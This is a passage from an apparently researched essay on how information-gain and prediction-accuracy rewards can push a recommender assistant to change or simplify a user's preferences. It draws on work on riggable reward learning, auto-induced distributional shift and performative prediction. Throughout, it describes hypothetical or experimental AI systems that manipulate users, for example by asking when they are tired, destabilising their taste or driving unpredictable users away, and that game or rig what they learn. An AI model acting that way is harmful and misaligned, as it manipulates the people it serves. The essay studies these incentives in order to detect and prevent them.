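A more recent failure involves questions on which people really disagree. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) used Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people with emotions from a list of 28. They kept a pre-trained language model fixed and sampled 30 versions of its final layer to form the ensemble. They then added training examples in 20 rounds of 500, selecting them by BALD, by total uncertainty or at random, and ran each selection rule three times.

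| Selection rule | Final accuracy in the three runs |
|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.461, 0.457, 0.457 |
| Random | 0.456, 0.453, 0.454 |
| BALD | 0.297, 0.084, 0.201 |

According to the theory of knowledge-seeking agents, BALD should have done best and noise should have hurt total uncertainty. Inoshita and Ueno attribute BALD's collapse to rare emotions. BALD scores each comment as though it were the only one being added. If the models disagree about a rare emotion, hundreds of similar comments can all score highly, even though those after the first few would add little. The training set then fills up with rare emotions, and the model does badly on common ones. Similarly, an assistant that planned a month of questions for Ruth all at once might ask only about sea shanties.

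This experiment does not show that the method separated noise from ignorance wrongly. Its estimates of aleatoric uncertainty were higher for emotions on which the labellers disagreed more. The rank correlation was 0.49 on the validation data and 0.34 on the test data. Other methods under the same training reached at most 0.29 on the validation data. These correlations are based on only about 23 emotions, and the 95% interval for the 0.49 figure runs from 0.10 to 0.78. The estimates may therefore be roughly right about which emotions are ambiguous and still lead to a bad choice of questions.

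Separating the two kinds of uncertainty matters less for some purposes. When Inoshita and Ueno tried to flag predictions that were likely to be wrong, total uncertainty worked better than the epistemic part alone (0.70 versus 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). An assistant doesn't need the separation to decide when not to trust its forecast, but it does need it when its estimate of what it doesn't know about Ruth determines what it asks or shows her next.

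### When the assistant takes noise for ignorance

A small error in separating what is unknown from what is random can be enough to bring back the noisy TV problem. Suppose the assistant wrongly counts a tenth of Ruth's randomness as something it could learn. As in the earlier example, it can ask whether she wants to go to a jazz club on Friday or which of two identical copies of a recording sounds better. It again starts at even odds on jazz and folk.

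| Answers so far about the club | True gain from asking about the club | Estimated gain from asking about the club | Estimated gain from asking about the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 bits | 0.58 bits | 0.10 bits |
| One "yes" | 0.21 bits | 0.26 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Two, both "yes" | 0.03 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.10 bits |

After two answers, the assistant switches to the identical copies. If the error persists, it has no reason to switch back, because the true gain from asking about the club would only shrink with further answers, while the estimated gain from the copies stays at 0.10. More good questions would delay the switch but not prevent it, as long as the gain from each one eventually runs out.

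This error can arise when the models in an ensemble have each fitted different noise in Ruth's past answers, so they disagree about choices that are really random. It can also arise when the model cannot represent indifference. Each inconsistent answer then looks like evidence of a more complicated taste, and the assistant asks again.

The false part of the reward is a tenth of the randomness in Ruth's choices, so the assistant also gains by making her more erratic. A question on which her answers split 90 to 10 has 0.47 bits of randomness and adds about 0.05 bits of false gain. If the assistant could make her undecided, with her answers split evenly, the false gain would roughly double to 0.10 bits. To do this, it might ask late at night, or offer pairs of recordings so similar that she picks one just to get past the question. An assistant trained to seek information would then be under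 some of the same pressure as one trained to seek surprise.

### When the assistant takes context or ambivalence for noise

The opposite error, mistaking an unknown cause for randomness, makes the assistant give up too soon. If Ruth has played the brass band march on about fifty of the hundred mornings it was offered, a model with no information about travel will be almost certain that she chooses at random. The estimated information gain from offering the march again is then close to zero, so an assistant that seeks information stops offering it, even though Ruth would play it on nine out of ten drives. An assistant rewarded for accuracy would also drop the march, because it can score higher with recordings that are easier to forecast.

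The developer couldn't detect this mistake from the model alone, because all its versions of Ruth lack the same information. They therefore agree, and an ensemble method classifies agreement on a 50% forecast as noise. The developer could add a record of how she travels and check whether the forecasts improve, but would first have to realize that travel might matter. Asking Ruth "What does it depend on?" might be quicker, if the assistant can use an answer that names a factor missing from its model.

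Ambivalence is a different problem, because more context may not resolve it. Suppose the assistant asks Ruth each week whether she wants to sing at the folk club, and she says yes about half the time because she loves singing but dreads performing. Her answers have the same entropy as her choices about the guitar tune, to which she is indifferent, because entropy measures how much her answers vary and doesn't show how much she cares. She loses nothing if the assistant stops asking about the guitar tune, but if it stops asking about the folk club and books her in (or doesn't) by default, it takes over a decision she was still making.

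When many people give answers, treating their disagreement as noise can erase minority views. Inoshita and Ueno object to the common practice of keeping only the majority label, because they regard disagreement over emotions as a feature of the emotions themselves. A routine adjustment can also hide this disagreement. After they tuned their model's confidence to match how often it agreed with the majority, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.19 to 0.08, but its forecasts moved further from the actual spread of people's answers. The adjustment doesn't always have this effect, since it improved both measures for two of the three simpler models trained on the same spread of answers.

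Some newer work on learned rewards treats disagreement as a warning. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives less weight to a reward when an ensemble disagrees about an action's value or when human ratings of the action vary. This is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents than with standard methods. But the raters were simulated, and the method assumes that rewards are more likely to be wrong where raters disagree. That assumption is reasonable if the raters are making errors about the same thing, but much less so for taste in music. If a company applied the discount to ratings pooled from all its users, a song that half of them love and half detest would be discounted more than one that everybody finds tolerable, even if every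 user was sure of their answer.

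## Why information-gain rewards favour preferences that keep changing

Even an assistant that perfectly separates ignorance from randomness will run out of things to learn about Ruth if her tastes never change, and its information-gain reward will then fall to zero. If her tastes keep changing, it always has more to learn, so an assistant that can affect how fast they change may have a reason to keep them changing.

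### A fixed preference is a finite supply

Suppose Ruth has one favourite among eight genres, and the assistant starts by giving each a probability of 1/8. The entropy of its belief is then 3 bits. It asks three yes/no questions that each halve the possibilities, so its probability for her true favourite rises to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. The assistant earns 1 bit for each doubling, or 3 bits in total, and couldn't earn more by asking different questions.

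*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) proves in general that the expected total information gain is at most the entropy of the initial belief. On average, the gain from each observation is the logarithm of the true hypothesis's new probability divided by its old one. Each observation's new probability is the next one's old probability, so when the logarithms are added, only the first and last probabilities remain. The last cannot exceed 1, so the expected total is at most the average of log(1/first probability), which is the entropy of the initial belief.

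This limit applies to the average, so a single case can exceed it. If the assistant starts 90% sure that Ruth likes jazz, its initial entropy is 0.47 bits, but if she turns out to like folk, it earns 3.32 bits for correcting the mistake.

An assistant can gain unlimited information about a preference on a continuous scale, because it can always measure the preference more finely, but the reward for each new answer still shrinks. If the assistant's initial uncertainty and the noise in each answer both have a variance of 1, the first answer yields 0.5 bits and the hundredth yields 0.007 bits.

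Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, take advantage of the finite supply of information. Their agent explores more when it expects to learn more, and they show that its probability of exploring falls to zero as the information runs out, leaving it to pursue its task. An assistant rewarded only for information gain has no other task, so once it knows Ruth's fixed taste, it earns reward only from policies that give it something new to learn.

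### Drift renews the supply

Now suppose Ruth's favourite has a 10% chance each night of switching to one of the other seven genres at random, and she names her favourite truthfully each morning. Her first answer still gives the assistant 3 bits, and each later one gives 0.75 bits on average. Over thirty mornings the assistant earns an average of 24.7 bits, compared with 3 if her favourite never changes.

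*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) describes this supply with the *entropy rate*. For a process whose rules stay the same, this is the uncertainty that remains about its next value when all the earlier values are known. Over the long run, nobody can gain information about the process faster than its entropy rate, which is 0.75 bits a night for Ruth. The rate depends on how unpredictable the changes are, not just on how many there are. If Ruth moved through the eight genres in a fixed order, her preference would change every night, but an assistant that knew the order would learn nothing from asking.

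In *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) compare fixed and changing environments by adding up how much each new observation would reveal about later ones. In a fixed environment the total equals the initial entropy, however long the learner continues, while in most changing environments of practical interest it grows in proportion to time.

A learner can waste effort on information that soon goes out of date. In one example, a player chooses one of two coins to toss and wins a dollar for heads. The first is known to land heads 99% of the time. The second always lands heads or always lands tails, but there is a 99% chance that a new coin of the same kind replaces it before the next toss. The best strategy is to toss the first coin every time, which earns an average of 99 cents a toss. Thompson sampling, a widely used method that picks a plausible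 guess about the world at random and acts as though it were true, tosses the second coin at least 49.5% of the time and earns an average of at most 75 cents.

A player using Thompson sampling is still trying to win money, but one rewarded only for information about the coins would toss the second coin every time, because each toss gives almost a full bit and there is nothing left to learn about the first.

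### Drift and noise in numbers

A *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, lets us separate the effects of change and noise. The figures below are a worked example and do not come from a published study.

Let x be how much more Ruth likes jazz than folk. Each night x changes by a random amount with an average of zero and a variance of q. Each morning she rates the two genres, and her answer equals x plus an error with a variance of r. The assistant knows q and r. Its uncertainty about x then goes through two steps a day:

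- Overnight, the variance of its belief grows from P to M = P + q.
- Her answer shrinks the variance to P = Mr/(M + r).

(Min and Russo give the same two steps for a quantity that also tends to return to its average.) After enough days the growth and the shrinkage balance. Substituting one equation into the other gives M² = qM + qr, and the positive solution is

M = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2.

Each answer reduces the variance of the assistant's belief from M to P, which lowers the belief's entropy by ½ log₂(M/P) = ½ log₂(1 + M/r) bits. The assistant's forecast of her next answer has variance M + r, where M reflects uncertainty about her taste and r reflects the error in her answer. Each doubling of this variance raises average surprisal by half a bit and lowers the accuracy score by the same amount.

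| Ruth | q | r | Information gain per answer | Variance of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed taste, clear answers | 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 |
| Some drift, clear answers | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 bits | 2 |
| Fast drift, clear answers | 2 | 1 | 0.95 bits | 3.73 |
| Some drift, noisy answers | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 bits | 5.69 |

The assistant gains the most information from a person whose taste changes quickly and who reports it clearly. It gets the most surprise from the person in the last row, but learns only half as much from each of their answers as it would from someone with the same drift and less noise. Its accuracy is highest for the person in the first row, whose taste doesn't change and whose answers aren't erratic.

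The information gain depends only on the ratio of q to r. If both are four times as large as in the second row, the gain is still 0.5 bits, although the variance of the forecast rises from 2 to 8. An assistant could therefore raise this reward in two ways. It could make Ruth's taste less stable, for example by playing her a run of unfamiliar music. It could also give her help that most people would welcome, making her answers clearer by asking when she is rested and offering recordings that differ obviously.

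### Charging for uncertainty that returns

The table counts what the assistant learns each morning but not what it loses each night, and the result depends on this choice. Aslanides used the fall in the belief's entropy as a reward, which is measured from the entropy recorded before each observation. The timing of this record makes no difference if the preference is fixed, but if the preference changes, the reward depends on whether the program records the entropy just before Ruth answers or the previous day, just after her last answer.

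In the second row, q is 0.5 and r is 1. Overnight the variance of the belief rises from 0.5 to 1, which adds 0.5 bits of entropy, and Ruth's answer then removes 0.5 bits. A program that rewards the *gross* gain compares the belief immediately before and after the answer, so it gives a reward of 0.5 bits every day. A program that rewards the *net* gain compares today's belief with yesterday's, so it gives a reward of zero, because the two are equally uncertain.

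When we add up the net gains, the intermediate entropies cancel, as in the proof for a fixed preference. Potential-based shaping, a way of rewarding progress, has the same property. The total over a finite interaction is the initial entropy minus the final entropy, so the assistant gets the highest total by being as certain as possible at the end. Changes in the preference before then matter much less. If Ruth's preference drifts with q at 0.5 for fifty answers and then stays fixed for fifty more, the net total is 2.85 bits, not far below the 3.33 bits if it never changes.

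This reversal depends on measuring information gain as the fall in entropy. If the developer instead measures the divergence between today's belief and yesterday's, the assistant again earns more from a person who changes. The two measures no longer agree on average once Ruth's taste has moved overnight. In the same example, the daily divergence averages 0.72 bits while the fall in entropy is zero, because the belief keeps moving without becoming more certain.

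### Which preference the assistant learns about

Rewarding the assistant for learning what Ruth preferred on the first day also reverses the result. Her later answers are still informative about that first-day preference, but each night of drift makes them less so. The next table gives the totals from a hundred daily answers when the initial variance and r are both 1.

| Drift variance q | Current taste, gross | Current taste, net | Original taste |
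|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 bits | 3.33 bits | 3.33 bits |
| 0.5 | 50 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.79 bits |
| 2 | 94.5 bits | 0.22 bits | 0.62 bits |

Ruth's first answer gives the assistant 0.5 bits of information about her original taste. When q is 2, her other ninety-nine answers together add only 0.12 bits. An assistant rewarded for this information would gain by keeping her taste from changing, because her later answers would then remain good evidence of her original taste.

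That is not obviously better for Ruth. Carroll and colleagues discuss a related danger for systems trained to satisfy a person's original preferences. In one of their examples, developers train a therapy chatbot to please a man called Charlie as he was when they recorded his preferences. If he endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking then, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Charlie's chatbot is trained to satisfy preferences, not to learn about them, but both objectives use an old preference as the standard and can give a system a reason to hold a person to it.

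An assistant can also be rewarded for learning the rule by which Ruth's taste changes. The 2021 proof by Cohen and colleagues covers hypotheses about how the whole environment works, including its random parts. For example, two hypotheses might be that Ruth switches genre on 10% of nights and that she switches on 20%. If the assistant is rewarded only for finding out which is right, its total reward is finite however often she switches. Once it knows the rate, each switch is just noise. Drift is therefore aleatoric uncertainty for this assistant, though it would be epistemic for one learning her current taste.

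Liu and colleagues' method, *predictive sampling*, explores according to how much an observation would help to predict later rewards, and in the coin example it tosses only the first coin. To apply this kind of target to Ruth, suppose that she likes either jazz or folk, tells the assistant which one every morning, and may switch overnight. If the assistant is rewarded for what today's answer adds to its knowledge of her future tastes, the reward is zero when she never switches, because the assistant already knew her taste from yesterday's answer. It is also zero when she switches half the time, because today's taste then doesn't help to predict tomorrow's. The reward peaks at about 0.21 bits when she switches on roughly one night in eight. By contrast, a gross reward for learning her taste today rises as she switches more often, up to 1 bit when she switches half the time.

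When the reward is for learning about a narrower target, fewer kinds of preference change increase it. In simulations, Min and Russo gave two options a shared component that rose and fell quickly and separate components that changed slowly. The rewards varied widely, but in the example they plot, the better option changed only five times in 1,000 periods. The speed of the shared changes had little effect on how well the learners chose. Similarly, an assistant rewarded only for learning which of two genres Ruth likes more would gain nothing by making her enjoy all music more one week and less the next; it would have to change which genre she prefers.

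### Learning processes that an agent can influence or rig

A learner that can change Ruth's preferences could make its beliefs about them correct by changing her, so it needs a stricter test than whether its final beliefs are correct. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) provides two such tests for an agent that must learn its goal while already pursuing it. The agent's *learning process* is the rule that turns everything it has done and observed into probabilities for the possible goals.

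A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent's final beliefs about its goal come only from learning facts about the environment that its actions do not determine. It is *unriggable* if no policy can shift the average of the goals the agent expects to end up with, and *riggable* otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

In one example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer of whichever parent they ask first. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor brings a reward of 1.

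| What the child knows beforehand | What choosing a parent does | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not what they agree on | Nothing, as both would give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Changes the answer if they disagree, but not the odds | Influenceable but unriggable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

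In the riggable case, the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. Even if asking the mother carried a penalty of 1 whichever career was right, the child would still ask her and score 9, although asking the father would be better by the standards of either career.

An unriggable process can also go wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap its goal so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

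Armstrong and colleagues then trained agents on a small grid, with money in one direction, a stethoscope in another, and the parents to either side. The correct career was the one the mother would name, and each step reduced the score by 0.1. When the agent already knew that the mother would say "banker", it still went to ask her before collecting the money, and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking and took the money. It scored this as 4.9, but the correct score was −0.1, and going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father because he was nearer, and its true average score was 2.45 instead of 5.0.

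These agents were maximising the reward they learned about, so their mistakes are not evidence of what an information seeker would do. An information seeker would have no reason to ask questions whose answers it already knew, and could raise its score only by making those answers uncertain again.

The distinction between the two tests still matters for Ruth. In the Kalman example, suppose the assistant can increase q, and the value of playing her jazz instead of folk is x. More drift makes her future taste harder to predict but does not change its average, because she is as likely to move towards jazz as towards folk. The process is therefore unriggable, even though the assistant has influenced it and increased its own gross information gain. A developer who tested only whether the assistant pushed users towards one genre would miss an assistant that kept their tastes changing.

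Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to make the goal depend on what would have happened without the agent. They compare three instructions about a message in an envelope. An agent told to follow the message that somebody wrote an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If it must follow the message that will be there in an hour, it can write the message itself. If it must follow the message that would have been there had nobody switched it on, it can still write a message, but it learns nothing about its goal by doing so.

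For Ruth, the equivalent target is the taste she would have had without the assistant. Her natural drift would still supply new information, but any drift the assistant added would only make her answers worse evidence about that taste. But nobody observes what Ruth would have liked, so the developers would have to specify in advance how to estimate it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

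### What the argument assumes

A gross reward for learning Ruth's current taste creates pressure to change it only if the assistant will also give up some reward now for more later, at least when unsettling her taste takes time. Suppose her taste drifts slowly on its own, with q at 0.05 and r at 1. An assistant that asks her every morning earns 0.16 bits each time. On alternate mornings it could instead skip the question and play unfamiliar music, which adds 2 to the variance of that night's drift. It would then earn 0.97 bits each time it asked, or 0.49 averaged over all mornings, about three times as much. If training credits only the same morning's gain, the assistant will always ask.

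For the reward to favour changing preferences, the assistant's model must also register the drift. In a Kalman filter, the fall in entropy depends on the model's values of q and r, not on what Ruth says. If the developer sets q to zero, this reward fades at a fixed rate even while her taste is changing. If the developer sets q to 0.5 and never revises it, the assistant earns 0.5 bits a day even if her taste hasn't changed in years. In both cases, the assistant gains nothing by changing her. It can gain from changing her when the model estimates q from her answers, or when the reward measures how far the belief actually moves. With the second kind of reward, even an assistant whose model wrongly assumes a fixed taste can benefit from change. If the true q is 0.5 and r is 1, the model keeps correcting its estimate, and the divergence settles at about 0.12 bits per answer.

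Finally, the assistant must be able to affect the drift. Playing unfamiliar music may do little to change a listener's settled tastes, but a far more capable system might experiment on people directly. Min and Russo, and Liu and colleagues, both rule out this influence by assuming that the world changes in the same way whatever the learner does. Their theorems and simulations are good evidence that change supplies new information, but they don't test whether a learner would cause change to get it. Armstrong and colleagues' agents did influence what they learned, but they did so to get a reward of 10, not to gain information.

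## Why prediction-accuracy objectives favour people who are easy to predict

Changing tastes can increase an information-gain reward, but they do not help an assistant rewarded for accuracy. In the drift calculation, its forecasts were best for the person whose taste never changed. This is because its log loss, or average surprisal, is the entropy of the person's choices plus the model's error, which is the divergence of the person's actual probabilities from the forecast. The assistant can reduce this loss by learning about Ruth, which lowers the model's error, or by influencing her in ways that lower the entropy of her choices.

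### Two ways to lower the loss

In the earlier example, Ruth plays 70% of the time with no pattern, and the assistant forecasts a 50% chance that she will play. It can correct its forecast to 70%, and it may also be able to change her habits so that she plays 95% of the time.

| Situation | Chance that Ruth plays | Forecast | Entropy | Model's error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 50% | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits | 1.00 bits |
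| After learning | 70% | 70% | 0.88 bits | 0 | 0.88 bits |
| After influence, with the old forecast | 95% | 70% | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.58 bits |
| After influence, with a new forecast | 95% | 95% | 0.29 bits | 0 | 0.29 bits |

Learning alone cannot bring the loss below 0.88 bits. Influencing the person lowers it by another 0.59 bits, and about half of that reduction occurs before the assistant updates its forecast. Counting correct forecasts gives a similar result. An assistant that always forecasts "play" is right 70% of the time before the change and 95% after it.

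Accuracy is not the same as engagement, though. If Ruth never plays anything, the entropy is zero and "skip" is always right. If she plays 5% of recordings, the log loss is 0.29 bits, the same as if she plays 95%. A company that wants plays would see these as opposite results, but an accuracy objective scores them equally. For a listener who now plays 30%, the easier route to a good score may be to put them off altogether with music they can't stand. (Russell's claim about predictable users concerned feeds that maximise clicks, for which a user who never clicks is the worst case.)

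Log loss also rewards an assistant much more for removing the last exceptions to a settled habit than for nudging someone who is undecided. Raising the probability of a listener's more likely choice from 50% to 55% reduces the expected loss by only 0.007 bits, while raising it from 90% to 95% reduces it by 0.18 bits, about 25 times as much. A score of one point per correct forecast would reward both changes equally.

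Real systems often still have plenty to learn about their users. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), members of a film service guessed how they would rate a film they had not yet seen. Their guesses were more accurate than the ratings forecast by the service's own recommender and by three others trained for the comparison, although the three trained recommenders ranked films about as well. The guesses also contained information missing from all the recommenders' forecasts. Some of the apparent randomness in people's ratings is therefore model error, which a recommender could reduce by asking users how they expect to rate films.

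Researchers also estimate how predictable users could be at best. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a family of methods based on Fano's inequality, which turns entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. For a choice among N options with entropy H, the accuracy a must satisfy

H ≤ h(a) + (1 − a) × log₂(N − 1),

where h(a) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability a. If Ruth's choice among eight genres has 2 bits of entropy, no system can predict it more than 63% of the time. At 1 bit the ceiling is 86%. These ceilings describe people as they behave now, so a system that can influence Ruth may be able to raise hers.

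### Changing people to fit the model

Influencing people can also lower the model's error, if it makes them behave more as the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this on volunteers in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers a goal from people's choices between examples of behaviour. To do so, it needs a *preference model*, a formula for how somebody with a given goal would choose.

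The volunteers learned the scoring of a simple delivery game and then compared pairs of short routes. One preference model assumes that people favour the route that earns more points. Another assumes that they favour the route with less *regret*, meaning that its moves are closer to the best possible play. In the first experiment, one group saw the points for each route and another saw the regret, with about 40 people in each group. Nobody told them to use these figures, but the matching model predicted their choices significantly better, as measured by log loss, than it predicted those of a control group.

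Training people to follow a model also worked, in groups of ten. When the researchers trained people in one game and tested them in another, the effect carried over for the model based on points but not for the one based on regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret while learning a new game was too tiring.

This is good evidence that an interface can make people's choices fit a model better, even when their goal stays the same. But the researchers chose the interventions themselves, to get better training data, so the experiments don't show that a learning system would find and use such interventions.

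### Two tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues studied whether a learner would use its influence to cause *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a system's data caused by its own outputs. They don't regard such a shift as bad in itself, since a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

The shift can come from changes in users' interests or in who uses the service. Suppose half of a service's listeners play 95% of what they are offered and the other half play 50%. The best possible accuracy in predicting plays is 72.5%. If the second half cancel their subscriptions, it rises to 95%, although nobody's taste has changed.

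Krueger and colleagues designed two "unit tests" to find out when training reveals an incentive to cause such a shift. The tests are so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

The first is a supervised-learning test in which a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂. Both have an average of zero, and the loss is the squared error, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the next y₁ will have no variance. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an average total loss of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the loss on that number but removes the whole loss on y₁, so the total falls to about 1.25. A program fails the test if it learns to reduce its loss this way.

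The second is a reinforcement-learning test based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous move. These are its rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains the agent half a point now but loses it a whole point in the next round. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages zero. Training counts only the current round's reward, so it should produce an agent that defects. Cooperation counts as failure here because it means the agent has learned to give up reward now to improve its future situation.

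### How selection reveals the incentive

Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still trained only on its immediate loss or reward, but large populations often failed both tests. A larger population is more likely to include a learner that happens to act in a way that improves its later scores, and shorter intervals create more chances to copy that learner.

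In the same way, a company that regularly kept the best-scoring copies of Ruth's assistant would favour any copy that happened to give its listener a jazz habit.

One explanation is that selection covers a longer period than the learner's own training. Agents also learned to cooperate when Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer procedure that raised total reward over several rounds, but not when the period was a single round. Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it selected after every round. They suggest that it also exploits a correlation: an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time, so its current reward tends to be higher.

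They tested this second explanation with *Q-learning*, which estimates the reward for each move and usually picks the move with the higher estimate. They used no outer selection and gave the agent no credit for future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so its estimates were weighted towards the −0.5 for repeated defection and the zero for repeated cooperation.

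In a larger set of 30 runs, which included the original five, ten failed. But the researchers had chosen the starting conditions to make failure possible. They gave each agent an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and began the game as though the agent had just cooperated. Without a start like this, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that ignoring future rewards does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often Q-learning would fail in practice.

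### The news simulation

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Users of that type then become more interested in the top article's topic. They also become more or less likely to use the service, depending on how much the top article interests them.

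The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. In each of 20 trials, the researchers ran 20 learners, each with its own copy of the users. They compared ordinary training with population-based training that selected for accuracy every ten steps.

Population-based training raised accuracy faster. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and sped up changes in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the service.

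The researchers also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training, both in interests and in the mix of users, when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive.

The shift is built into the simulation, where showing an article always increases interest in its topic, so the result is not evidence of how easily real readers change. It does show that a different training method can increase the shift, even with the same objective and the same rules for how users respond. The pattern held only when the types of user were about equally common at the start and loyalty was set to change faster than interests.

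People may also leave a service because it predicts them badly. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) models users who choose between platforms partly by a fixed preference and partly by how accurately each platform predicts them. Each platform then learns from people who already prefer it and people it already predicts well. A platform in this model can't change anyone's underlying preference, but its accuracy can still look good because the people it would predict badly have gone elsewhere.

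### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* as a remedy, in which several learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates moves on before it can benefit, and the extra point goes to the rival that takes its place. The selection process is therefore less likely to copy the cooperator.

In the unit tests, swapping reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, in which agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning agent ended up mostly cooperating.

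In the news simulation, swapping had no significant effect on the speed or size of the shift under population-based training, and it mainly slowed learning under ordinary training. The copies began with identical users, but the users diverged as different recommenders changed them. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable here because the best recommendation may differ between copies.

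Ruth and her neighbours differ from the start, so a music service that gave her a different assistant each morning would have this problem immediately. Swapping assistants also removes only the advantage one assistant has over others in the same rotation. If the company compared two groups of assistants, each rotating among its own listeners, the group that made its listeners more predictable would still score higher.

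### Forecasts that change what they predict

The recommenders in these experiments influence people by choosing what to show them. A forecast can also change behaviour because people hear about it or act on it. The field of *performative prediction* studies both effects.

Perdomo et al. (2020) distinguish between *performatively stable* and *performatively optimal* models. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged, and optimal if no other model would have a lower loss once in use. They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast.

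To adapt their example to Ruth, suppose the assistant displays its forecast beside each recording. She plays 70% of recordings when the forecast is 50%, and each five-point increase in the forecast raises her chance of playing by one point. If the assistant forecasts 70%, she plays 74%. If it retrains and forecasts 74%, she plays 74.8%. With more retraining, the forecast and her behaviour converge at 75%, the stable point.

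The optimal forecast is higher. Expected squared error splits into randomness and model error, as log loss does:

| Forecast | Chance that Ruth plays | Randomness | Model's error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.179 | 0.004 | 0.183 |

The exaggerated forecast scores better because it removes more randomness than it adds error. For a listener who would otherwise play 30%, the optimal forecast is 17%, which lowers the actual figure to 23%. Both listeners move away from 50%, in opposite directions. Retraining also moves Ruth, by five points, but the improvement in score from making her more predictable is not the cause. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together under certain conditions, including a limit on how strongly people respond to a change in the model.

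There can also be several stable points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers consider the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money, and a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove correct if published. The entropy is 0.97 bits at 60% and 0.47 bits at both 10% and 90%, so among these three honest forecasts, the log loss favours 10% and 90% equally, even though the bank is probably safe at 10% and probably faces a run at 90%.

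Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training methods that treat the outcome as fixed while they adjust the forecast. The system then doesn't choose an end point because it scores well, and where it ends up depends on where it started. This removes the pressure, but the world may still become more predictable. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at exactly 60% stays there under repeated retraining. It falls to 10% from any lower starting point and rises to 90% from nearly any higher one.

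### When forecasts defeat themselves

Forecasts can push outcomes towards them or away from them. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) compares the two cases. If outcomes drift towards the forecast, the forecaster scores best by exaggerating, as in Ruth's example. If extreme forecasts push outcomes back towards 50%, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win, the forecaster scores better by understating the favourite's chances. In both cases, the score favours the forecast that helps make the outcome more predictable.

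A private forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad when it claims that a model's predictions are performative whenever they concern people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the distinction between private and public forecasts to a 1954 paper by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani.

Public forecasts can also make a model less accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of parents who buy books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success at school. If the children don't read them, the number of books becomes a worse predictor of their success.

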